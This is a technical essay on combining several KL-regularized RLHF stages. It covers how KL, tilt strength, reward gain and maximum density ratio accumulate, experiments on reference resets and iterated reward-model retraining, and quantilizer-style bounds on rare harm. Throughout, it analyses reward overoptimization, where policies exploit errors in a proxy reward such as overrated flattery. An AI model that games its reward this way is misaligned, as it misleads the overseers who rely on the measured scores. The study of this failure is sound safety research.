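In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps. The normal case predicts this if each step adds the same tilt. They measured distance as d = √KL and fitted true reward in a single run with d(a − b log d), where a and b are constants. The true reward came from a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement.

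They then used this formula to predict the effect of iterated training, in which developers collect new human feedback and retrain the reward model between rounds. They assumed that a and b stay the same and that d adds across rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total reward is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

So splitting the same total distance into k rounds should gain b d log k. They listed checking these assumptions as future work.

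*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL. It explains this with the small-tilt argument that reward changes in proportion to a small change in the policy, while KL changes with its square. The initial policy was not optimized for the reward, so there was no reason for the proportional effect to vanish.

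For exact tilts with a shared reward, the assumption that √KL adds across stages works well in some cases and badly in others. For the two binary stages, adding √KL and squaring the sum gives 1.54 nats, close to the true 1.58. With a third stage, the estimate is 2.35, which exceeds both the true 2.15 and the ceiling of 2.30. For the two exponential stages, it is 1.81, well below the true 2.39.

A retrained reward model also changes the direction of optimization. Suppose two rewards are jointly normal among human answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Optimizing each reward in one stage at λ = 1 gives a total KL of 1 + ρ nats. If ρ = 1, the total is 2 nats and the stages' √KL values add. If ρ = 0, the total is 1 nat and their KL values add. Successive reward models that learn from overlapping data probably have a positive correlation below 1, so adding √KL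 overstates the distance and adding KL understates it.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) suggests replacing √KL with a length in Fisher geometry, which is the sum of many tiny steps along a path between policies, each of length √(2 KL). When every tilt uses the same reward, the path length is ∫ √Var_t(r) dt, so the lengths of successive stages add for any reward distribution. In the binary example, the two stages have lengths of 0.83 and 0.90, for a total of 1.73.

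Later experiments confirm that distance accumulates but don't establish a rule for how. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter model, with new comparisons and a new reward model each time. When each round continued from the previous policy, KL from the original fine-tuned model compounded, so later rounds started far from it. KL also compounded, though less by design, when each round started from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights. Restarting each round from the original model prevented this accumulation and made training less prone to overoptimization.

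The choice of rule matters when setting a KL budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) models true reward as rising roughly with √KL up to a turning point and then falling, and examines how the budget should depend on the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. This budget limits KL from the base policy. If √KL adds, two stages that each stay within the budget relative to their own reference policies could end up at four times the budget.

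### Choosing a measure of optimization strength

Total KL is an incomplete measure of optimization, even when it is measured correctly. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods, partly because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. In their experiments, best-of-n with 60,000 samples reached only about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning runs of Wolf and colleagues passed 200 nats, but this does not mean that those runs optimized twenty times as hard.

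The table sets out four alternatives, with values for two stages at β = 0.5 in the binary example.

| Measure | What it describes | How it combines for a shared reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt strength, λ | How strongly reward differences change relative probabilities | Adds | 4 |
| KL from π_H | How different a typical answer's probability is from its human value | Exceeds the sum | 1.58 nats |
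| Reward gain | How much the average measured score has risen | Adds | 0.76 |
| Maximum density ratio | How much likelier the most favoured answer has become | Multiplies | 8.6 |

**Tilt strength**, λ, is the most direct description of what the developer asked for. It also determines how much errors in the reward can matter. Dong and colleagues prove that if a learned reward is always within ε of the true one, tilting by the learned reward instead changes the probability of any event by at most (e^(2λε) − 1)/2. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.11 at λ = 2 and 0.25 at λ = 4. But using λ as a measure requires near-ideal training and a common reward scale, and λ doesn't show how much behaviour changed. In the binary example, raising λ from 6 to 20 increases KL only from 2.15 to 2.30 nats.

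**KL** applies to any policy, whether or not it is a tilt, and someone with access to both models can estimate it from samples. It doesn't show whether the change was harmful. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, one of which the proxy reward overrates. One policy lowers the overrated answer's probability from 33% to 15% and has a KL of 0.280 nats. Another exploits the error by raising that probability to 40%, yet its KL is only 0.013 nats.

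An average can also hide large changes in how often rare outcomes occur. In the normal example, people produce a reward above 4 about three times in 100,000. After two stages, with a total KL of 2 nats, the combined policy does so 2.3% of the time, about 700 times as often.

**Reward gain** measures how much optimization increased the reward it targeted. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more similar when compared by proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same true reward, but its true reward peaked higher. Reward gain depends on the base rate, is capped when the reward is capped, and can't distinguish better answers from answers that exploit the reward.

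The KL needed for a given reward gain can also vary within one algorithm. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* reports that a stronger KL penalty reached the same training reward at a lower KL. This fits the Pythagorean result that an exact tilt reaches a given average reward with the least KL, since a stronger penalty discourages changes that don't raise the reward. Gao and colleagues found the same for the proxy score, but the penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL.

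**Maximum density ratio** is the strictest of the four measures and matters most for bounding rare harms. A bound on it also bounds KL, because the average log-ratio can't exceed the largest one. But the ratio can be infinite even when KL is low. With normally distributed rewards, this happens after a single stage, when KL is only 0.5 nats. The maximum ratio is hard to measure in a language model because the answer that has it may never appear in a sample.

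For stacked training, it makes sense to report both the sum of the tilt strengths, in common reward units, and the KL of the final policy from one fixed model of human behaviour. The sum measures the intended optimization and the KL the resulting movement. A developer can estimate this KL without the intermediate models by sampling answers from the final model and averaging their log-probability under that model minus their log-probability under the model of human behaviour.

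## Do trained models follow the addition rule?

Trained models follow the addition rule only loosely. In one experiment, training in several mild stages should in theory have produced almost the same policy as training in one strong stage. The two models scored similarly on the training reward, but the one trained in several stages wrote better summaries. Training can stop before it reaches the ideal policy, miss rare answers, or change probabilities in ways unrelated to the reward, and these errors can carry over from one stage to the next.

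### Several mild stages against one strong one

Ackermann and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model and scored the final summaries. The policy trained only on the smaller model's scores, the proxy reward, so the gold scores show whether the summaries really improved.

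One run kept its reference fixed and used β = 0.06. The other used β = 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps. By step 1,200, the run with resets had completed six stages. Its ideal effective temperature was therefore 0.3/6 = 0.05, a slightly stronger tilt than the fixed run's.

At that point the two runs had roughly the same proxy reward, as the rule predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Two exact tilts of nearly equal strength would be nearly the same policy and would score about the same on any measure. At least one run must therefore have ended at a policy other than its ideal one. The matching proxy scores don't rule this out, because many policies have the same average reward.

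The main comparison covered four models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

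For ideal policies, resets should give no advantage, because a single run can reach any total tilt with the right β. For Pythia 1B, the search covered β from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Six stages with resets would have effective temperatures between 0.033 and 0.067, which fall within the range searched with a fixed reference. The tie that the rule predicts appears only for Qwen 1.5B.

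Ackermann and colleagues also checked whether a weaker penalty could explain the gains. With Pythia 1B, no fixed β they tried matched the resets. They then kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in stage i. If every stage converges, this schedule passes through the same sequence of ideal policies as the resets. It did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

### Why the route to the optimum matters

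Part of the difference may come from incomplete optimization. Suppose reward is 0 or 1, β = 0.3, and the first two stages reached their optimum, so together they have added 2/0.3, or 6.67, to the log-odds of success. At the start of the third stage, a reset brings the penalty to zero, and the full reward difference of 1 favours successful answers. With the schedule, the penalty is 0.1 per nat from the original reference, so it cancels 0.1 × 6.67 = 0.67 of the reward difference and leaves 0.33 in favour of successful answers.

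In both methods, the gradient reaches zero when the total reaches 10. Before that, resets make the gradient i times as large in stage i, so it is three times as large in stage 3. With 200 steps per stage, this could affect how close the policy gets to its optimum, although Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales gradients and probably reduces the difference.

The same factor applies to changes unrelated to reward. In the third stage, a penalty of 0.3 towards the latest reference opposes new changes of this kind three times as strongly as a penalty of 0.1 towards the original. The next reset then adds any remaining changes to the reference. Ackermann and colleagues give a similar explanation for the schedule's weaker result, which is that resets hold the policy near the good region found in the previous stage.

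Their main explanation concerns sharp maxima, where a small change in the model's weights causes a large drop in reward. If true quality varies smoothly between similar answers, a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably a mistake. They found that the gradient jumps after each reset and shrinks once the reward levels off. With Pythia 1B, sharpness and the reward model's error shrank along with the gradient, so the next stage started where the reward model was more accurate. This is a correlation, and their supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which doesn't hold for text.

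On this account, longer stages should help, and in runs of 1,500 steps they did give a better gold reward for a given KL from the initial model. But a run has time for seven complete stages of 200 steps and only three of 400, so the nominal total tilt also falls by more than half. The experiment can't separate the benefit of finishing each stage from the benefit of optimizing less.

### Where resets helped less

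Results were weaker on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. Here the language model GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. The table gives win rates in percent for Qwen 2.5 models.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
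| Gradient penalty, no KL | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets beat the fixed reference only for the smallest model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model with three random seeds. Resets scored lower than the fixed reference with two seeds (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%) and higher with the third (42.4% against 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. The runs for the smallest and largest models lasted up to 500 steps, which allows only two resets at 200 steps per stage, and early stopping may have reduced that number.

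The best method in the table penalizes large gradients directly. Its success supports the sharpness explanation, but the addition rule doesn't apply to it because it has no KL penalty and therefore no temperature to add.

Resets also did little for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Trust Region DPO, a variant that resets the reference during training, is meant to prevent DPO from lowering the probability of both answers in a pair. On TL;DR, its win rate differed from ordinary DPO's by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets help less here because DPO has no learned reward with sharp peaks to avoid.

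*Scaling Up RL* uses resets to stop the KL penalty from dominating the loss. If that were their only benefit, a smaller β should work equally well, but on TL;DR it did not. That result may not carry over to reasoning tasks with a reliable verifier, where there is less reward error to avoid.

### Drawing new samples between stages

Shu and colleagues compared one round of weighted imitation with repeated rounds on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval). The one-shot version trained on a fixed set of 8 or 16 answers per prompt, sampled from the starting model. The refreshed version sampled new answers from the trained model before each further round. The table gives the best checkpoint's accuracy in percent.

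| Task and model | Start | One-shot | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.3 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.0 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.4 | 92.4 | 94.1 |

Refreshing added 1.0 to 1.7 points. The direction of the change fits the rule, since a second tilt should raise the success rate further. But each figure comes from a single run. The refreshed runs also had more data, and three of them reached their best checkpoint after more training steps. Shu and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

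Average accuracy is also weak evidence of the tilt's strength. Suppose a model averages 88%. If it succeeds 88% of the time on every problem, a tilt of strength 1 raises the average to 95%. If it always solves 88% of the problems and never solves the rest, no tilt changes the average. Estimating an effective temperature therefore requires the success rate on each problem before and after training.

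In another comparison, Shu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers from the same starting model, weighting the answers in two different ways. Exponential weights gave 90.7% on GSM8K and 62.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Using the reward itself as the weight gave 89.2% and 58.4%. They interpret the difference in scores as a sign that changing the target changes the trained policy.

However, this result is weak evidence that training reached either target. With a pass/fail reward, weighting by the reward itself targets a policy that always succeeds, so it should have produced higher accuracy than exponential weighting. It didn't, so some other difference between the runs must have outweighed this advantage. One possibility is that the exponential weights were normalized for each prompt, while raw rewards give easy prompts more influence. The runs did not vary normalization separately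 from the type of weighting.

### When the good answers are missing

Fresh sampling matters most when good answers are rare. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, applying the exact tilt in stages and drawing fresh samples at each stage is more likely to find a good answer than drawing all the samples at once from the starting model. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are good and β = 0.5. Sixteen samples from the starting model include a good answer 15% of the time. If the developer instead draws eight, applies the tilt and draws eight more, the chance rises to 48%, because the tilt raises the share of good answers to 7%.

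But that calculation assumes that the first stage worked. At a 1% success rate, eight samples contain no good answer 92% of the time. The weights for that prompt are then all equal, so the samples don't show the model what a good answer looks like. The model can still improve on the prompt by learning from others, but not necessarily as much as it would under the exact tilt. The addition rule is therefore least reliable on prompts where people or models rarely succeed, even though the ideal formula predicts the largest relative changes there.

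### Many small tilts towards a known target

Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, tested repeated tilting on a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Their data were points in a plane that formed two equal clusters, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the reward was four times a point's height. Errors are easier to see in this case because the exact tilt is known. With λ = 1, it moves both clusters up by 2 and leaves their shapes unchanged.

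They divided this tilt into 20, 50, 100 or 200 equal parts. For each part, they drew 1,000 points from the current model and trained the next model to match the current one plus a small correction, which they estimated from how reward varied among those points. With 20 parts, each ideal step has a KL of 0.01 nats from the previous policy, while the full tilt has a KL of 4 nats from the base.

| Number of tilts | Negative log-likelihood (nats) | Squared error of the mean |
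|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 6.94 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 7.23 | 2.16 |
| 200 | 6.34 | 1.59 |

Lower is better in both columns. On the base distribution, the original model had a negative log-likelihood of 3.28 and a squared error of 0.0043. The target is only a shifted copy of that distribution, so a model could in principle fit it equally well. Pachebat and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the target for all four numbers of tilts, but the fits in the table are much worse than the original model's fit to the base distribution.

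The fit also doesn't improve steadily with more tilts. In theory, the total error should shrink in proportion to the number of tilts, because the error in each correction shrinks with the square of that number. But every round also adds error from its finite sample and imperfect training, and these errors can build up over more rounds. Pachebat and colleagues estimate each correction from a single sample and list reducing the resulting noise as future work.

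This is a toy problem, and its method of approximating a tilt is specific to diffusion models, but accumulated error is also a concern for language models. Shu and colleagues bound how much less reward a policy trained by repeated weighted imitation can earn than a comparison policy. Each round's departure from the exact tilt adds a term to the bound.

### Changes unrelated to the reward

The ideal tilt sets the probability of each answer separately, but a neural network can't, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all answers. An update that makes one good answer more likely also changes the probabilities of answers that were not in the sample, in ways that may have little to do with reward.

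Zhou and colleagues measured how large this effect is for a single update. They took 128 problems from MATH with 64 answers to each, computed an update from 16 of the answers, and tested it on the other 48. They calculated the cosine similarity between the actual change in log-probability and the change that a tilt with λ = 1 would produce. A value of 1 means that the actual changes are proportional to the intended ones, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

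| Base model | Answers behind the update | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.66 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.71 | 0.075 |

The similarity was about nine times lower on held-out answers to the same problems. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the mean-square movement that followed the intended direction. This share was between 34% and 51% for the answers used in the update and about 0.5% for the held-out answers.

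Chance does not explain the remaining similarity. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the answers to each problem, the upper end of the 95% range for similarity was at most 0.026. The larger test set did not cause the drop either, since groups of 16 held-out answers gave nearly the same averages. However, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers for all three models, so the answers were not sampled from the policies being tested. The experiment also examined one small update rather than a complete training stage.

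Repeated passes over the same answers can make the unrelated movement much larger. In a second test on Qwen3-8B-Base, a simple update with no limit on how far each token's probability could move changed the log-probability of held-out answers by a typical 3.7 nats after one pass and 27 nats after four. The similarity to a tilt of strength 0.8 rose only from 0.009 to 0.019. Such a tilt can't change any log-probability by more than 0.8 nats when rewards lie between 0 and 1. BRAT, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, limits the movement of each token. After four passes with BRAT, the typical change was 2.7 nats and the similarity was 0.049.

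A model can become much better at a task even when similarity is low, meaning that most of the change in its log-probabilities lies outside the intended tilt. In a separate training run with BRAT, accuracy on the MATH-500 test set rose from 61.2% to 79.6%.

The similarity after many updates depends on whether the unrelated changes repeat. If each update uses new samples and its unrelated changes are independent of earlier ones, those changes partly cancel, while the changes that follow the reward add up in full. Starting from a similarity of 0.07, 100 updates of equal size would then raise it to about 0.57. If the same unrelated changes recur in every update, the similarity stays at 0.07 however long training continues. Real training probably falls between these cases, since the samples are new but the parameters and the reward model's mistakes persist.

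### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In many practical pipelines, the reward also changes between rounds. Wolf and colleagues, for example, retrained their reward model in each of four rounds. The total exponent is then a sum of different rewards instead of a multiple of a single reward. In their setup, the latest policy generated the answers in each new comparison, so the later rewards also depended on the results of earlier rounds.

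The experiment does not test the β/K formula. Its penalty coefficient was 0.0001, a nominal tilt strength of 10,000 per round. At that strength, the ideal policy would give almost only the highest-scoring answers unless differences in reward were tiny. The limit of 6,000 training steps per round probably affected where each round ended far more than the penalty did.

For ideal policies, a better reward model can repair earlier mistakes because exponents add. At equal temperatures, if the first reward model overrates an answer and the second underrates it by the same amount, the errors cancel. In the experiment, however, runs that continued from the previous policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that combined the comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original fine-tuned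 model improved every time.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety after prolonged optimization. An exact tilt can restore any answer whose probability is above zero, but training on a policy's own samples can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces. An early stage can therefore limit what later stages achieve, even when they could reverse its effect under the addition rule.

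Starting each round from a mixture of old and new weights worked better. Average results improved steadily, though the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. Results with this approach improved considerably when the reward model grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters. Still, the most reliable approach was to restart from the original model each round and train each reward model on all the comparisons so far.

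### Measuring the combined tilt directly

Win rates and accuracies test the addition rule only indirectly. The rule itself predicts a number for any two answers y and y′ to the same prompt:

log[π₂(y)/π_H(y)] − log[π₂(y′)/π_H(y′)] = [r₁(y) − r₁(y′)]/β₁ + [r₂(y) − r₂(y′)]/β₂

Given the final model, a model of the human base policy and both rewards, one can compute the two sides for many pairs and fit a line. A slope of 1 would mean the stages achieved their full nominal tilt, and a slope of 0.5 would mean they achieved half of it. Scatter around the line would show how much the policy changed for other reasons.

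None of the experiments above measured this on a model trained with reward-weighted imitation and then KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning, while Shu and colleagues repeated weighted imitation. Zhou and colleagues' cosine similarity is a related measure, but it describes updates from a single batch of answers. Song and Zhu estimated the strength of each round, but only for single-step choices in simple tasks.

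For long answers, the measurement would need a lot of data. If the correlation between the two sides were 0.07, it would take about 800 independent pairs to distinguish the slope from zero, and about 20,000 to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. When the reward is 0 or 1, a developer can use a check that needs less data. For prompts where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the developer can estimate the success rate on each prompt before and after a stage and compare the change in log-odds with 1/β. This measures the achieved strength of each stage, but it can't detect changes among answers with the same reward.

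## What does the combined strength mean for a safety guarantee based on human behaviour?

People rarely cause disasters when they answer questions, so a model that stays close to human behaviour should rarely cause them either. This is the main safety argument for anchoring training to the human base policy. This argument requires a definition of "close", and the strongest guarantee comes from limiting how much more likely any answer can become.

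### From probability ratios to a bound on harm

Let c(y) be the harm that answer y causes, which is zero or positive. Suppose that no answer is more than M times as likely under a policy π as under π_H. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ M Σ π_H(y) c(y) = M E_{π_H}[c]

Expected harm is at most M times the human level. The developer doesn't need to know c, so the bound covers harms that nobody thought to include in the reward. No smaller factor works for every kind of harm, because all the harm might come from the answer whose probability grew M-fold.

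The argument assumes that M times the human level of harm is acceptable. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives an intuition for trusting human behaviour to this extent. People who write a reward function may forget some failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The reward then penalizes the common mistakes, and the bound limits the harm from rare ones.

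Jessica Taylor built this guarantee into an agent design, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions people would take. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so M = 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. If people would almost never lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness, a quantilizer is unlikely to do so, even if its utility function gives that plan a high score.

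Quantilizers also achieve the highest expected utility of any policy with the same M. If no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, a policy maximizes expected utility by multiplying the probabilities of the best actions by 1/q until they add up to one.

For an exponential tilt of π_H, the largest ratio belongs to the answers with the highest reward, r_max:

M = exp(λ r_max − ψ(λ))

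In the example with 10% approval, one stage at β = 0.5 gives M = 4.5, and a second stage with the same reward raises it to 8.6. A quantilizer with q = 1/8.6, or about 11.6%, has the same bound. If the reward is pass/fail and the quantilizer breaks ties at random, it is also the same policy as the two-stage one. The top 11.6% of human answers then consists of the approved 10% and another 1.6% drawn at random from the rest, so about 86% of the quantilizer's answers are approved.

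With graded rewards, the two policies differ. If the rewards of human answers follow a standard normal distribution, the 12% quantilizer has an average reward of 1.68 and a KL divergence from π_H of 2.15 nats. A tilt with the same average reward has a KL divergence of 1.41 nats, but no finite M. The tilt achieves the highest average reward possible under a limit on KL, and the quantilizer does so under a limit on M.

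### Multiplying the bounds of each stage

Density ratios multiply across stages. If the largest ratio is M₁ in the first stage and M₂ in the second, no answer can become more than M₁M₂ times as likely as it was among people. This holds whether or not the stages are exponential tilts.

| Step | Largest ratio to the step's own reference |
|---|---|
| Tilt with rewards between 0 and 1 | At most exp(1/β) |
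| Keeping the top fraction q | 1/q |
| Pass/fail filter with pass rate p | 1/p |
| Best-of-n | At most n |

The product equals M when the same answer gains most at every stage, as in the example, where 4.5 × 1.9 = 8.6. Otherwise it is larger than M. If the second stage penalizes approval at β = 1, the largest ratio is 4.5 in the first stage, for approved answers, and 1.4 in the second, for unapproved ones. Their product is 6.3, but no answer ends up more than 2.3 times as likely as it was among people.

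A guarantee that a developer computes against π₁ covers only the increase from the second stage. Suppose people give some harmful but approved answer one time in 10,000. The first stage raises that rate to 4.5 in 10,000 under π₁, and the second multiplies it by 1.9, so the final rate is 8.6 in 10,000.

The figure of 1.9 is still correct for π₁, and a developer could use it after measuring how harmful π₁ is. Rare harms are hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 answers without a single case, and the reviewers must be able to recognize the harm. People also have much more experience with human behaviour than with the behaviour of an intermediate model.

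These bounds all apply to a single decision. If harms add up over many decisions, M still limits the total relative to people making the same number of decisions. But some harms require a particular combination of actions, and then the ratios multiply across decisions as well as across stages. In the example, the chance that ten independent answers are all approved is one in 10 billion for people, about one in 2,900 after one stage, and 22% after two. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to perform poorly in repeated games.

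The guarantee is also weak when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low value. If people's actions often do great harm that is offset by equally great benefits, the guarantee permits M times the harm without ensuring that the benefits grow with it.

### Is a second stage always worse?

A second stage usually raises M, but it may also improve the answers. Splitting the optimization of a single reward into stages doesn't change the ideal result or the guarantee, but a second stage can change them if it uses a new reward with different errors.

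Suppose a reward equals true value plus an error. Among human answers, value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Tilting by this reward with strength λ raises the average value and the average error by λ each. Two stages at λ = 1 therefore raise average true value by 2, whichever such reward models they use. If the reward models share the same error, its average also rises by 2. If their errors are independent, the average of each rises by only 1, because each error appears in only one stage's exponent.

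| | One stage | Two stages, shared error | Two stages, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in true value | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in each error | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| KL from π_H (nats) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Chance that a given error exceeds 3 | 2.3% | 16% | 2.3% |

Among people, a given error exceeds 3 about 0.13% of the time. If the errors are independent, the second stage doubles the gain in true value without making large errors in the first reward more common, but it adds a second reward that can also be wrong. If the errors have correlation ρ, each rises by 1 + ρ on average, and the total KL is 3 + ρ nats.

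The advantage comes from the second reward model rather than the second stage, because a developer could get the same ideal policy by averaging the two rewards and running one stage at λ = 2. Stacking is therefore no worse than averaging reward models, as long as the developer chose the total strength deliberately.

In tasks with many steps, KL regularization averages successive value estimates, as in POLITEX. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues, 2020) uses this effect to prove a performance bound that depends on the average of the estimation errors, which would otherwise accumulate. The bound grows linearly rather than quadratically with the task's horizon (the number of steps over which rewards matter).

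Averaging does nothing about an error that every round shares, such as a tendency to overrate flattery.

*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) analyses tilts that use several imperfect rewards because the true reward is unavailable. When the total strength λ of the tilt is small, the KL divergence from the intended policy to the actual one is about λ²/2 times the variance of the combined reward's error. In the Gaussian case, this formula is exact at any strength. With an error variance of 1 and a strength of 1 per stage, the divergence is 0.5 nats after one stage and 2 nats after two stages that share the same error. If the two stages' errors are independent instead, averaging them halves the variance, and the divergence is 1 nat.

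MARTINI learns how to combine the rewards from a small set of true ratings or rankings. With true ratings, the ideal combination is the best prediction of true value from the available rewards. In the normal case with independent errors, this prediction is one third of the sum of the two rewards, whereas the plain average is half of the sum. Using this prediction at λ = 2 lowers the divergence from 1 nat to 0.67 nats, because it weakens the overall tilt to account for the noise.

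No combination of surrogate rewards can recover information that all of them lack. Sargood and colleagues prove that a combination's average squared error can't fall below the variance in true reward that remains once all the surrogate rewards are known. They also show that one answer can score higher than another on every surrogate reward and still have a lower true reward. Agreement among several reward models is therefore not enough to justify a stronger tilt.

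Error averaging also can't explain why Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries with reference resets, since those runs used the same reward model throughout. They caution that their own explanation covers only errors from sharp peaks in the reward, so a policy could still settle where the reward is smooth but wrong.

### What a KL budget guarantees

Developers usually limit KL instead of M, which gives a much weaker guarantee about rare harms. Suppose people cause some harm one time in 10,000, and a safety analyst knows only that the total KL in the two-stage example is 1.58 nats. By the closed form for two outcomes, a policy within 1.58 nats of human behaviour could cause the harm up to 23% of the time. If the analyst also knows that the policy is an exact tilt by approval, the limit falls to 8.6 in 10,000. An analyst who mistakes the second stage's own KL of 0.36 nats for the distance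 from human behaviour would calculate the first limit as 6.5% instead of 23%.

KL gives a more useful guarantee about average reward errors if those errors have a limited range. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the errors lie in an interval of width W, the average error can change by at most W√(KL/2) between the base policy and the trained one. With W = 1, the limit is 0.89 for the total KL and 0.42 for the second stage alone. Wahi notes that the limit applies only to error added relative to the base and doesn't guarantee better task performance.

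*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly separates what a penalty controls from what it guarantees about correctness. A KL penalty controls distance from a reference, while a gradient penalty controls how sensitive the verifier's average score is to small changes in the model's parameters. A policy can stay close to the reference and keep that sensitivity low, yet still give wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

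### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can fail completely when errors have no upper limit and extreme ones are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. It proves that if the reward distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average reward and any limit above zero on KL from the base, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

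The proof uses a high reward cutoff t and raises the total probability of answers above it to c/t, where c is a constant. These answers have a reward of at least t, so they add at least c to the average reward. As t grows, the policy produces them less often, and its KL goes to zero.

For example, suppose a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, and c = 10. The table also gives the Rényi divergence of order 2. KL is the average of log(π/π_H) under π, while this divergence averages π/π_H under π first and then takes the logarithm.

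| Cutoff | Human probability of exceeding it | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 10 trillion |

Both policies gain the same average reward. The second policy's KL divergence from human behaviour is 500 times smaller, but its M is a million times larger. If the extreme rewards are all errors, neither policy gains any true value.

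A KL limit allows these policies, but training may not find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* says that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. Its tests of two open reward models suggested light tails. One test used a search algorithm to find token sequences that the Starling 7B reward model rated highly. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats from Llama 2 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

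The paper proves that true value keeps rising as β shrinks if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. The normal case above is an example. Independence probably fails in practice, and the paper suggests this may explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. In its counterexample, errors average zero at every level of true value but vary widely only among mediocre answers. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks mediocre answers with large errors, so true value stops rising.

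One response is to limit the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, M cannot exceed exp(λ) for any tilt, but that bound is 485 million at β = 0.05. *Catastrophic Goodhart* warns that limiting the reward can also misstate the goal. For instance, a trading agent rewarded on clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both are clipped to the same reward.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. Rényi divergence connects the two measures in this section, since it approaches KL as the order approaches 1 and equals log M at infinite order. It never decreases as the order rises, and higher orders penalize large ratios more heavily, as the table shows for order 2.

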